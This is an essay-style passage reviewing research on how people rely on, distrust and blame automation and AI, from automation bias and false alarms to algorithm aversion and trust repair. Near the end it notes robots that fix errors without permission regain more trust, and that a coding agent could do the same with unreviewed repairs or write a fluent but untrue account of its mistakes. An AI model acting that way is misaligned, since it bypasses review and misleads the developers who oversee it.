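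Measured against this ideal, participants whose automation had constant high reliability monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this doesn't fit complacency, which should develop as people get used to a reliable machine. Their result casts doubt on the idea that monitoring gradually declines. It casts less doubt on the simpler claim that these participants looked too little, since their monitoring was the least efficient by the same standard.

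The optimal rate of checking depends on how missed failures are weighted, and Bagheri and Jamieson's choice is debatable. They scored the gauges by the share of failures a person missed, so missing both of two failures counted as much as missing all seven of seven. This largely explains why reliability made almost no difference to the optimal rate. If each missed failure does the same amount of harm, as the formula above assumes, then automation that fails less often needs fewer checks.

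Some evidence of bias remains despite the objection. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures, with no significant difference between the groups on the joystick and fuel tasks. If the other participants were saving attention by neglecting the gauges, they gained no measurable advantage on those tasks, though they may have been less tired. This also complicates the attention account, which implies that attention withdrawn from the gauges goes to the competing tasks. The attention may have gone there without improving the scores, or it may not have gone to anything useful.

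The students who spent time opening the right readings but didn't take them in are even harder to describe as rational. A check that cannot find an error is useless, so a person sensibly trying to save effort would either have skipped the readings or read them properly. Skitka's students also had little to gain by not checking, since a glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate would have exposed the aid's mistake.

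In other cases, checking less looks more like good judgement than complacency. Over three blocks with a reliable aid, the students in Manzey and colleagues' first group opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. They had learned which checks mattered, though someone who only counted clicks would have thought they were becoming careless.

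### Experience, expertise and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome this. Practice with a machine that works well mostly gives people more reasons not to check it. In one experiment that Gawron reviews, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

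Some people are also more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes a study of 40 undergraduates who first completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, designed to measure their potential for complacency. High scorers were worse at monitoring an automated system. They were also worse at a manual joystick task, so they were evidently not neglecting the monitoring to do better at that task.

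The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues did not support the idea that people become steadily more likely to follow an aid's wrong diagnosis as its successes accumulate. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed its wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference was not statistically significant, and a session of about two hours may be too short to show an effect that builds up over months of work.

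Telling people to be careful does not seem to help much. Before the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues told students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses before starting a repair. More than two in five still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The 2010 review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

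Letting people see the machine fail works better. In a 2008 study using a similar life-support simulation, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, participants generally made this mistake because they had not verified the diagnosis properly, and those who had never experienced a failure, for example during training, were more likely to skip verification.

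The 2012 experiment measured the effect of a single failure. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.5%). In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, and the others opened 92.0%.

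The early failure also reduced the students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. A manager who only surveyed the students at the end of the third block would have concluded that they had largely got over the failure, and would have needed the log to see that they were still more careful.

This doesn't prove that exposure to failure cures a bias. One wrong answer among the first few is good evidence that a machine is less reliable than it seemed, so the students may simply have raised their estimate of p and checked accordingly. If so, training that stages failures far more often than the real system produces them could lead people to spend 12 minutes on checks that are worth three, or to stop using a helpful tool. Trainers can reduce that risk by also telling people the system's actual error rate.

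It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Manzey and colleagues tested their students in the same session and with the same aid. Among software developers, the effect of a visible failure appears to be short-lived.

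## When do people ignore automation that is right?

The best-documented reason people ignore automation that is right is that it has given false alarms before. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, cites Parasuraman and Riley's accounts of disasters in which people disregarded warnings they considered untrustworthy. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. It is a form of disuse, which means relying on automation too little, and it can develop even when the alarm is quite accurate.

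### How an accurate alarm can be mostly wrong

Suppose a warning system checks 10,000 machine parts, of which 1% are faulty. It catches 90% of the faulty parts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty parts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound parts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All parts | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are true, or about 15%. In general, if b is the share of parts that are faulty, h the share of faulty parts that the system catches and f the share of sound parts that it wrongly flags, then the share of warnings that are true is

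h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here the probability that a warning is correct is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. It is this low because sound parts outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% false-alarm rate among the sound parts produces more warnings than the faulty parts do.

An operator who investigates these warnings finds five or six false alarms for every real fault. Ignoring a warning saves time and usually does no harm. Any harm it does cause may go unnoticed, as it can when people skip checks. Operators therefore learn from experience that warnings are safe to ignore.

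Acting on that lesson can lose far more time than it saves. If investigating a warning takes ten minutes and each missed fault loses 20 hours, ignoring all 585 warnings saves 97.5 hours but loses 1,800. Ignoring them would save time overall only if each missed fault lost less than about 65 minutes. Most of this system's warnings are false, but the chance of a fault is still 15% when there is a warning, compared with 1% overall.

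Designers can reduce false alarms by making a warning system less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more faults. For half the warnings in this example to be true while the system still catches 90% of faults, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Dzindolet and colleagues also mention experiments by James Bliss and others in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect. That could help where people underrate an alarm, but would do little for operators who already know that 85% of their warnings are false.

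### Responding to warnings and relying on silence

In theory, the two responses that Meyer distinguished, acting on a warning and relying on silence, should be independent. More false alarms should make people slower to act on warnings, and more missed faults should make them monitor more closely when there is no warning.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. A fault occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid announced all 40 faults but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

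Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. They were even slower than students with no aid, who responded to the same faults in 0.91 seconds. The delay suggests that students were checking the gauge before responding to an alarm. Students with the miss-prone aid showed no such delay and responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

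Students with the miss-prone aid knew that it would miss faults, so they watched the gauge more. They overlooked only about 5% of the faults it failed to announce, a far smaller share than in Skitka's experiment, but the extra monitoring made their tracking worse.

However, false alarms also made students less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a fault, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But they tracked the target significantly worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. They also distinguished faults from normal readings less accurately than students with no aid.

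*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". When only 75% of red cues were correct, students stopped using the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. Lowering the accuracy of the green cues from 95% to 75% did not significantly change how students responded to the red ones.

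Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm once they have any reason to doubt the system. Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but a simple difference in visibility cannot explain this study's result, because students saw a cue on every aided trial and learned after each one whether their answer was correct. Results are mixed on whether misses make people slightly less willing to act on warnings. There is more consistent evidence that false alarms make people less willing both to act on warnings and to rely on their absence.

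### Ignored warnings in software

Software developers face a similar problem with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and flag possible bugs. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, developers and professional reviewers checked warnings from an internal tool by hand. After filtering, the dataset in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) contained 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs, so about 24% of the warnings were correct, though the share before filtering may have been different. A developer who dismissed every warning in the dataset unread would have been right about three times out of four but would have missed all 105 bugs.

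*Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected warnings from 500 popular C projects, including 1,889 that developers had acted on and 39,052 labelled as false alarms. Figures like these are weaker evidence of disuse than they seem, because developers may ignore a warning without having judged it. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) counts any unaddressed warning as non-actionable, but acknowledges that some developers may not have known the warnings existed.

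*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a survey at Microsoft in which developers were willing to let a tool miss some bugs in exchange for far fewer false alarms. That is understandable, but developers immediately notice the few minutes they lose to a false alarm and may not notice a missed bug until it does damage. The same review describes a study in which developers engaged with security warnings much more in projects where someone was specifically responsible for security. Appointing such a person may help, although projects that already take warnings seriously may be more likely to appoint one. Developers may learn to click through a coding agent's permission requests much as they learn to dismiss warnings.

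### Mistakes on easy tasks

Some errors reduce people's trust in automation more than others. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson published two experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made mistakes on either difficult trials alone or both kinds. When the aid failed on easy trials, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where its help was most valuable.

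They seem to have inferred that an aid that misses an obvious target has no chance of finding a hidden one. This is a good rule for judging people, since someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do long division. It can mislead when the tasks that are hard for a machine are not the ones that are hard for a person. A detector that responds only to brightness might miss a man in a red coat against an equally bright green hedge, whom anyone could see, and still find a camouflaged soldier from a faint shadow.

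Language models can also fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones that people find hard. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports that people expected an AI system to do better on maths questions that humans find easy, and revised their beliefs about it accordingly, although its performance was unrelated to how hard humans found the questions. But in *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the tested models missed some words more than 92% of the time, although more than 80% of people found them.

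The same inference can also lead to over-reliance. People who see a model answer a hard question well may trust it with an easier one that it will get wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

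Newer experiments suggest that easy mistakes have a smaller effect than the 2006 result might imply. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

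Easy errors did significantly lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them, so trust again changed without a measurable change in reliance. The average bid may also hide an effect. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes would partly cancel out. Madhavan and her colleagues looked at difficult trials, where an unjustified loss of confidence would show.

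In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 more. Most of the penalty was therefore for missing a person at all. The extra 12 points may partly reflect danger, since people who are easy to see tend to be closer to the train.

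### Preferring one's own answer

People sometimes reject an aid even when they know it does better than they do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw the output of an automated "contrast detector" only after making each decision. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen photographs, and they had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's.

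Of the students who learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions over the detector's. In a related experiment by Moes and others, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. This resembles algorithm aversion, though here people chose between the machine and themselves.

Distrust only partly explains why students in one experiment ignored the detector. When asked to explain their choice, 23% wrote that they trusted it less than themselves, while others felt that a reward should depend on their own work. A student who wants to earn the coupons fairly may ignore the detector despite knowing it is better, so the 81% figure probably overstates how many would have ignored it in a real search for soldiers.

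Committing to an answer first can also make a good aid look bad. Suppose a student is wrong on 20% of photographs and the aid on 10%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 photographs, they will disagree on 26 on average, and the aid will be right on 18 of those. But a student who is confident in each answer and never learns the correct ones will count all 26 as the aid's mistakes. Feedback should correct this impression, and Dzindolet and colleagues report that it reduced disuse in a later experiment. However, most of the students in the 81% group were evidently not persuaded by their final scores.

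In another experiment with the same kind of photographs, students saw the detector's advice before they decided. They were wrong 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that seeing the advice first leads to misuse, while deciding first leads to disuse.

The comparison suggests that order matters, but it does not isolate the effect of order, because the advice-first experiment measured errors on individual photographs and the decision-first experiments measured a single choice about payment. The figures of 27% and 13% also don't prove over-reliance, because even someone who used a good aid ideally would make more errors when it was wrong. A better test would vary only the order and measure how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one, or kept a wrong answer when the advice was right. The question matters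 in practice because deciding first, a recommended safeguard against over-reliance, may also lead people to reject good advice.

### Too much and too little in the same session

One person can rely both too much and too little on the same system within an hour. Students in Dixon and colleagues' study who used the aid prone to false alarms followed 35% of those false alarms, yet they also kept checking the gauge when the aid was silent, even though the aid never missed a fault.

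People can ignore automation that is right because they do not adjust their reliance enough to the quality of its advice. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Participants tended to underuse the aid, though their low use was more appropriate when the aid was less reliable. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance with an aid fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people had most to gain from relying on it. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study would also have done better by simply following the cues.

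Most systems are better at some parts of a job than others, so a person who defers to one equally on everything will defer too little on some parts and too much on others. The coding agent in the customer-record case might write database queries better than the developer but have less information about the company's customers. The developer could waste an hour rewriting a sound query and then fail to question the agent's assumption that no two customers share an e-mail address.

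People may also rely on a system more or less over time even when its reliability stays the same. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-warning system. They trusted the system less and thought it was less reliable when its errors were more recent. If their behaviour followed their trust, they would check too much just after an error and too little after a long run without one.

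## Do people forgive a tool's error more readily than a person's?

Experiments give little support to the idea that people forgive a tool's error more readily than a person's. In some, people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake, and in more recent ones they lose about as much. People do become more tolerant of a machine's errors when someone explains why it makes them, even if that tolerance is unwarranted.

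### The perfect automation schema

The traditional view in human factors is that people judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's. On this view, people expect more of a machine and trust it more at first, but after an error they trust it less than a person who has also made one. Researchers attribute this to a perfect automation schema, the belief that machines work perfectly or not at all. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments on a visual detection task with nearly 275 students, and Madhavan and Wiegmann developed the argument in a 2007 review.

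For someone who holds that belief, a sharp loss of trust after one error is quite reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a new machine is flawless and a 10% chance that it is faulty and gets one task in five wrong. The user then expects errors on 2% of tasks. One error shows that the machine is faulty, so the expected rate rises to 20%. Suppose the user also thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be careful, with errors on 5% of tasks, or careless, with errors on 15%. The expected rate is 10%, and one error raises it only to 12.5%. The user at first expected fewer errors from the machine than from the colleague, but expects more after each has made one mistake. The user's mistake, if there was one, was to think that the machine was probably flawless.

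*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes Prahl and Van Swol's direct test of the claim. Participants made 14 forecasts about the running of operating theatres, such as how long surgery would take on average, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. After that, people advised by a computer reduced their use of the advice more than people advised by a person did. This is strong evidence for the traditional view because the mistake was identical and the researchers measured reliance, not just opinion.

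### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence, from experiments in which people bet money on forecasts. In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted from application data how well business students had done. A statistical model also made predictions for these students. Before betting, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's results instead, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next ten students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

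People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast better. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 and their own $1.38. The same happened when participants predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

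Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. The table compares average confidence, on a five-point scale, between the control group and people who had seen only the model's results or only the human's.

| Task and human forecaster | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Human, unseen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
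| Students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

In the first study, seeing the results lowered participants' confidence in the model by 0.55 points and in their own forecasts by 0.23. When the human forecaster was a stranger, the drops were much closer, at 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the stranger. Some of the apparent harshness towards machines may therefore be leniency towards oneself, as with the students who preferred to be paid for their own decisions about camouflaged soldiers. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the stranger made larger errors than the model, so confidence in the stranger should have fallen more.

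Some loss of confidence was also justified. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 16.7. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. People who had seen the model's results estimated its score at 15.2, and people who had seen their own results estimated theirs at 8.4, both about half the control group's estimates. Participants still overrated the model and expected it to be exactly right nearly twice as often as themselves. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that machines work perfectly or not at all.

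Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. Correcting an inflated opinion of a machine, even fairly, can therefore lead people to abandon it when it does better than they do. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have seen the model's errors as permanent.

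Algorithm aversion may be fairly easy to reduce. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Developers can usually edit what a coding agent produces, so they may be more willing than the study's participants to keep using an imperfect agent.

### Experts, novices and machines

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin tested the perfect automation schema and found nearly the reverse. They ran three online experiments, each with a final sample of about 270 to 280 people. Participants made ten decisions with advice from an AI system, a conventional decision-support program or an experienced colleague. They assessed loan applications, or estimated how much of a simulated X-ray might show malignant tissue or how much of the material in a chemical container was reactive.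 For half the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. In the loan task, for example, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and large debts.

Participants trusted the human colleague most in all three experiments. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust for loans was 84.7 in the colleague and 76.4 in the AI system, compared with 82.6 and 65.7 for X-rays, and 78.8 and 66.8 for the chemical plant. The conventional program scored much the same as the AI. After the wrong recommendation, trust fell significantly in the X-ray and chemical tasks. In the loan task it fell from 81.5 to 77.7, which was just short of statistical significance. The researchers found no sign in any experiment that people were more lenient towards the colleague.

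Each experiment took about ten minutes, and the colleague was only a description on a screen. The researchers told participants that their adviser was more than 90% reliable, which may have discouraged them from expecting perfection. They also excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether those people had trusted it too much or had not paid attention. This may have removed some of the most forgiving participants.

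The preference for humans reversed when participants imagined being judged themselves. Participants in the loan experiment rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would like each type of adviser alone to assess them. They gave the conventional program 3.9, the AI 3.7 and the human 2.8. They may have thought a machine would be less biased.

Unlike the people in earlier studies, the colleague was an expert. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this mattered by comparing an AI with both a human expert and a human novice on the simulated X-ray task. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Some studies find that people start out trusting machines more than humans and others find the opposite, perhaps because the studies compare machines with humans of different expertise.

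That distinction cannot explain why a machine should lose more trust after an error. Rieger and colleagues found no difference in how readily participants forgave the expert, the novice and the AI after a failure. On the traditional view, the AI should have lost more trust than the novice, because participants expected more of it. Trust fell when the advice became imperfect and recovered when it was perfect again. The researchers measured behaviour as well as attitudes, so a gap between what people say and what they do cannot fully explain the conflict with Prahl and Van Swol's experiment. The difference in tasks may explain it, but testing that would require an experiment using both tasks with the same kinds of adviser.

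Other evidence suggests that trust in a machine can change gradually. Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda* summarises an experiment in which 30 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of an automatic quality monitor. Their trust started below the monitor's accuracy and moved towards it with repeated use. People who thought machines were either perfect or useless would have changed their trust more abruptly.

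Even so, failures changed trust more than successes did in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), in which 75 people took 40 memory tests with an automated aid and rated their trust after each one. A failure also reduced trust more when the final outcome was bad. A developer who catches an agent's mistake during review may therefore lose less trust in the agent than one who hears about the same mistake from a customer.

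### Less blame and less forgiveness

Renier and colleagues measured a wider range of reactions in a vignette study. They recruited 880 people to read about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage was wrongly rejected. Some read that a human had made the mistake and others that an algorithm had. The table gives the average reactions, on scales from 1 to 5, of the 709 people who passed the researchers' checks.

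| Reaction | Algorithm's error | Human's error |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the error acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Feels negative emotions | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blames the decision-maker | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Forgives the decision-maker | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Would improve the algorithm or train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Would stop using the algorithm or fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |

Readers blamed the algorithm less than a person but also forgave it less. One possible explanation is that people see little sense in forgiving an algorithm, because forgiveness usually means giving up a grievance against someone who could have done better. Renier and colleagues interpret blame and forgiveness as reactions that people largely reserve for other humans.

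"Just a tool" can mean that a tool is not at fault or that its error is more acceptable than a person's. These are separate claims, because someone can believe that a tool is not at fault and still find its error less acceptable than a person's.

The largest gap, between stopping use of an algorithm and firing a person, is the weakest evidence about forgiveness. Readers could have judged the two errors equally serious and still answered differently, because only firing takes away someone's livelihood. The differences in acceptance and emotion are fairer comparisons, but they are only about a fifth of a point.

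The study also tested whether high expectations make people judge an algorithm's error more harshly. Some readers of the algorithm version were told that the algorithm usually performed better than humans, and others that it performed equally well. If people resent a machine's errors because they expected better, those told it was better should have reacted more strongly, but the two groups did not differ in how acceptable they found the error or how negative they felt. The test was rather weak because the researchers had to exclude more than 250 participants who failed a check on whether they had taken in this information.

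### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

An experiment on explanations comes closest to testing the "just a tool" excuse. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues again used the search for camouflaged soldiers with the "contrast detector". According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, 219 students took part in three experiments. The researchers told them roughly how the detector worked and warned them that it was not always accurate. Students rated their trust in the detector and in themselves before and after the task. The detector made either half or twice as many errors as unaided students, depending on the condition.

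At first, the students considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Shading from trees sometimes looks like a human form, so the detector could mistake it for a soldier. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the detector more, "even when the trust was unwarranted", as it would be with a detector that made twice as many errors as they did.

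The explanation did not include the detector's error rate. It may have worked by making errors seem normal, so that users did not expect the detector to be flawless and were less surprised by each new error.

Relying more on a machine after an explanation can be sensible if the explanation shows where the errors occur. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 of 100 photographs, and 16 of those errors occur among the 20 photographs with heavy tree shadow. A student who knows this can ignore the detector on those 20 and rely on it for the other 80, where it is right 95% of the time. But a student who concludes only that the mistakes are understandable, and follows the detector on all 100, will make 20 errors. Dzindolet and colleagues found that reliance increased even where it was unwarranted, which suggests that some students used the explanation in the second way.

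If the developers knew that the agent had assumed, when the customer records were merged, that each e-mail address belonged to one person, they could look for similar assumptions about telephone numbers or delivery addresses. The excuse that the agent is just a tool and all tools make mistakes would not help them find such assumptions, but it might restore their confidence just as well. The effect on confidence is a guess, because Dzindolet and colleagues tested a specific explanation and not a general excuse.

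Language models make explanations easy to produce. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people who read long written explanations from an AI tend to believe plausible ones without examining them closely, and so rely on the AI too much. Those explanations supported the AI's answers rather than accounting for its errors, but a language model can write an equally fluent account of why it went wrong, whether or not that account is true.

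### Apologies, promises and repairs

Trust repair means trying to win back trust after an error, and much of the research on it concerns robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. It also describes a study in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to external factors and the least effective to a lack of integrity. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that a robot's apology works better than a denial if the apology accepts responsibility, and that a denial can be worse than no response. These findings are compatible if people accept an outside cause as an explanation but object when a robot denies a failure they have just seen.

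*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier research that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses to an error. Detailed explanations also work better than general acknowledgements. Timing may matter too. In a simulated emergency described in *When Robots Say No*, fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair trust after its mistake than when it tried during the mistake.

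Even successful attempts to repair trust may recover only part of the loss. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that gathered information fell from 74.2 after a success to 54.1 after a failure. It rose to 61.8 when the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, recovering 38% of the loss. When the robot delivered materials, the recovery was 44%.

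*WSM-Aware HRI* also reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at repairing trust as errors accumulate, and that breaking a promise to do better reduces trust more than a simpler response would have. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) adds that people find it hard to trust a system that performs poorly even when it explains itself. Dzindolet and colleagues found that an explanation can win unwarranted trust for a poor system, but given these results, that trust probably won't last if people keep seeing the system fail.

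There is less evidence about repairing trust in language models. Ashktorab and Buccella (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people pairs of chatbot responses, each containing an error, an apology and a correction. The errors were factual mistakes, fabrications or biased answers, and the apologies were formulaic, empathic or explanatory. People generally preferred explanatory apologies, although this varied with the type of error and the person. The study measured which apology people liked, and that may not predict whether they would trust or check the chatbot's next answer.

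Dreslin and Baweja collected comments from eight employees of a US national laboratory on a language model's answers to a set of questions. The researchers had deliberately made one answer wrong, and all eight noticed the error. One wrote that earlier answers had been "wrong or creepy", so the model could not be trusted, and worried about people who saw only one nearly correct answer: "How would they know to be suspicious?!" Eight volunteers are too few to show how common such reactions are, but the worry is reasonable, because people who don't notice an error have no reason to trust the tool less.

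Restoring trust is not always desirable. The developer who approved the customer-record merge after a two-second look had probably trusted the agent too much, and an apology that fully restored that trust would recreate the problem. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* also describes an experiment in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than robots that waited for approval. If developers react the same way, a coding agent could regain their trust by making repairs they never get to review.

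## Who is blamed when a machine errs, and does calling it a tool matter?

People blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake in some experiments and less in others. The difference depends largely on whether a person shared control and how independently the machine seemed to act. What the machine is called appears to matter less, although none of the main experiments varied only whether it was called a "tool".

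People who call a machine "just a tool" may mean that its error should not count against it, that the person using it is at fault, or that the person is excused. The results also have different implications for these claims.

### The same mistake by a person and by a machine

Much of the evidence comes from hypothetical car crashes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and their colleagues asked US residents about cars with a main driver and a second driver who watched and could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Every crash killed a pedestrian. In some, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve away. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility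 on separate 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

When only the second driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine, by about 17 points.

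In a second study, the machine's rating fell when it had a human partner. Participants gave it 76 points when it was the only driver, 60 when it drove with a person watching, and 49 when it watched a person driving. This partly supports the claim that the person using a tool is at fault. But people who thought a tool could not be at fault would have rated the machine close to zero, and even its lowest rating was about half the scale.

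The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The gap between person and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies, and 11 when 375 people read the case as a realistic newspaper article. When a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults read such articles, the gap was 2.6 points. Since the last two studies presented the case the same way, the drop is probably due to the difference in participants.

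The developer who approved the customer-record merge was in much the same position as a person supervising an automated car. The Psychologist describes an online study by Niek Beckers and colleagues in which people put most of the blame for a crash on the supervising driver, even though the researchers argue that such drivers could not reasonably have avoided it. People may therefore blame a supervisor for not doing something that hardly anyone could have done.

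In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) looked at cars with only one driver. Their participants, 198 in one study and 317 in another, read about crashes in which either a person or a machine had made the mistake, and they blamed the machine more.

The researchers had expected people to blame each kind of driver less for mistakes in situations that are hard for that driver. A split-second decision may be hard for a person, while a machine may have difficulty in a situation outside its training, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants did generally blame drivers less in harder situations. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. But participants blamed the machine slightly more than the person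 in both the unfamiliar and the complex situations.

High expectations of machines do not obviously explain this result, because participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. However, they answered that question after reading about several crashes, so their answers may not show what they expected beforehand. Franklin and colleagues suggest people may hold a machine to a higher standard even if they think it is the worse driver.

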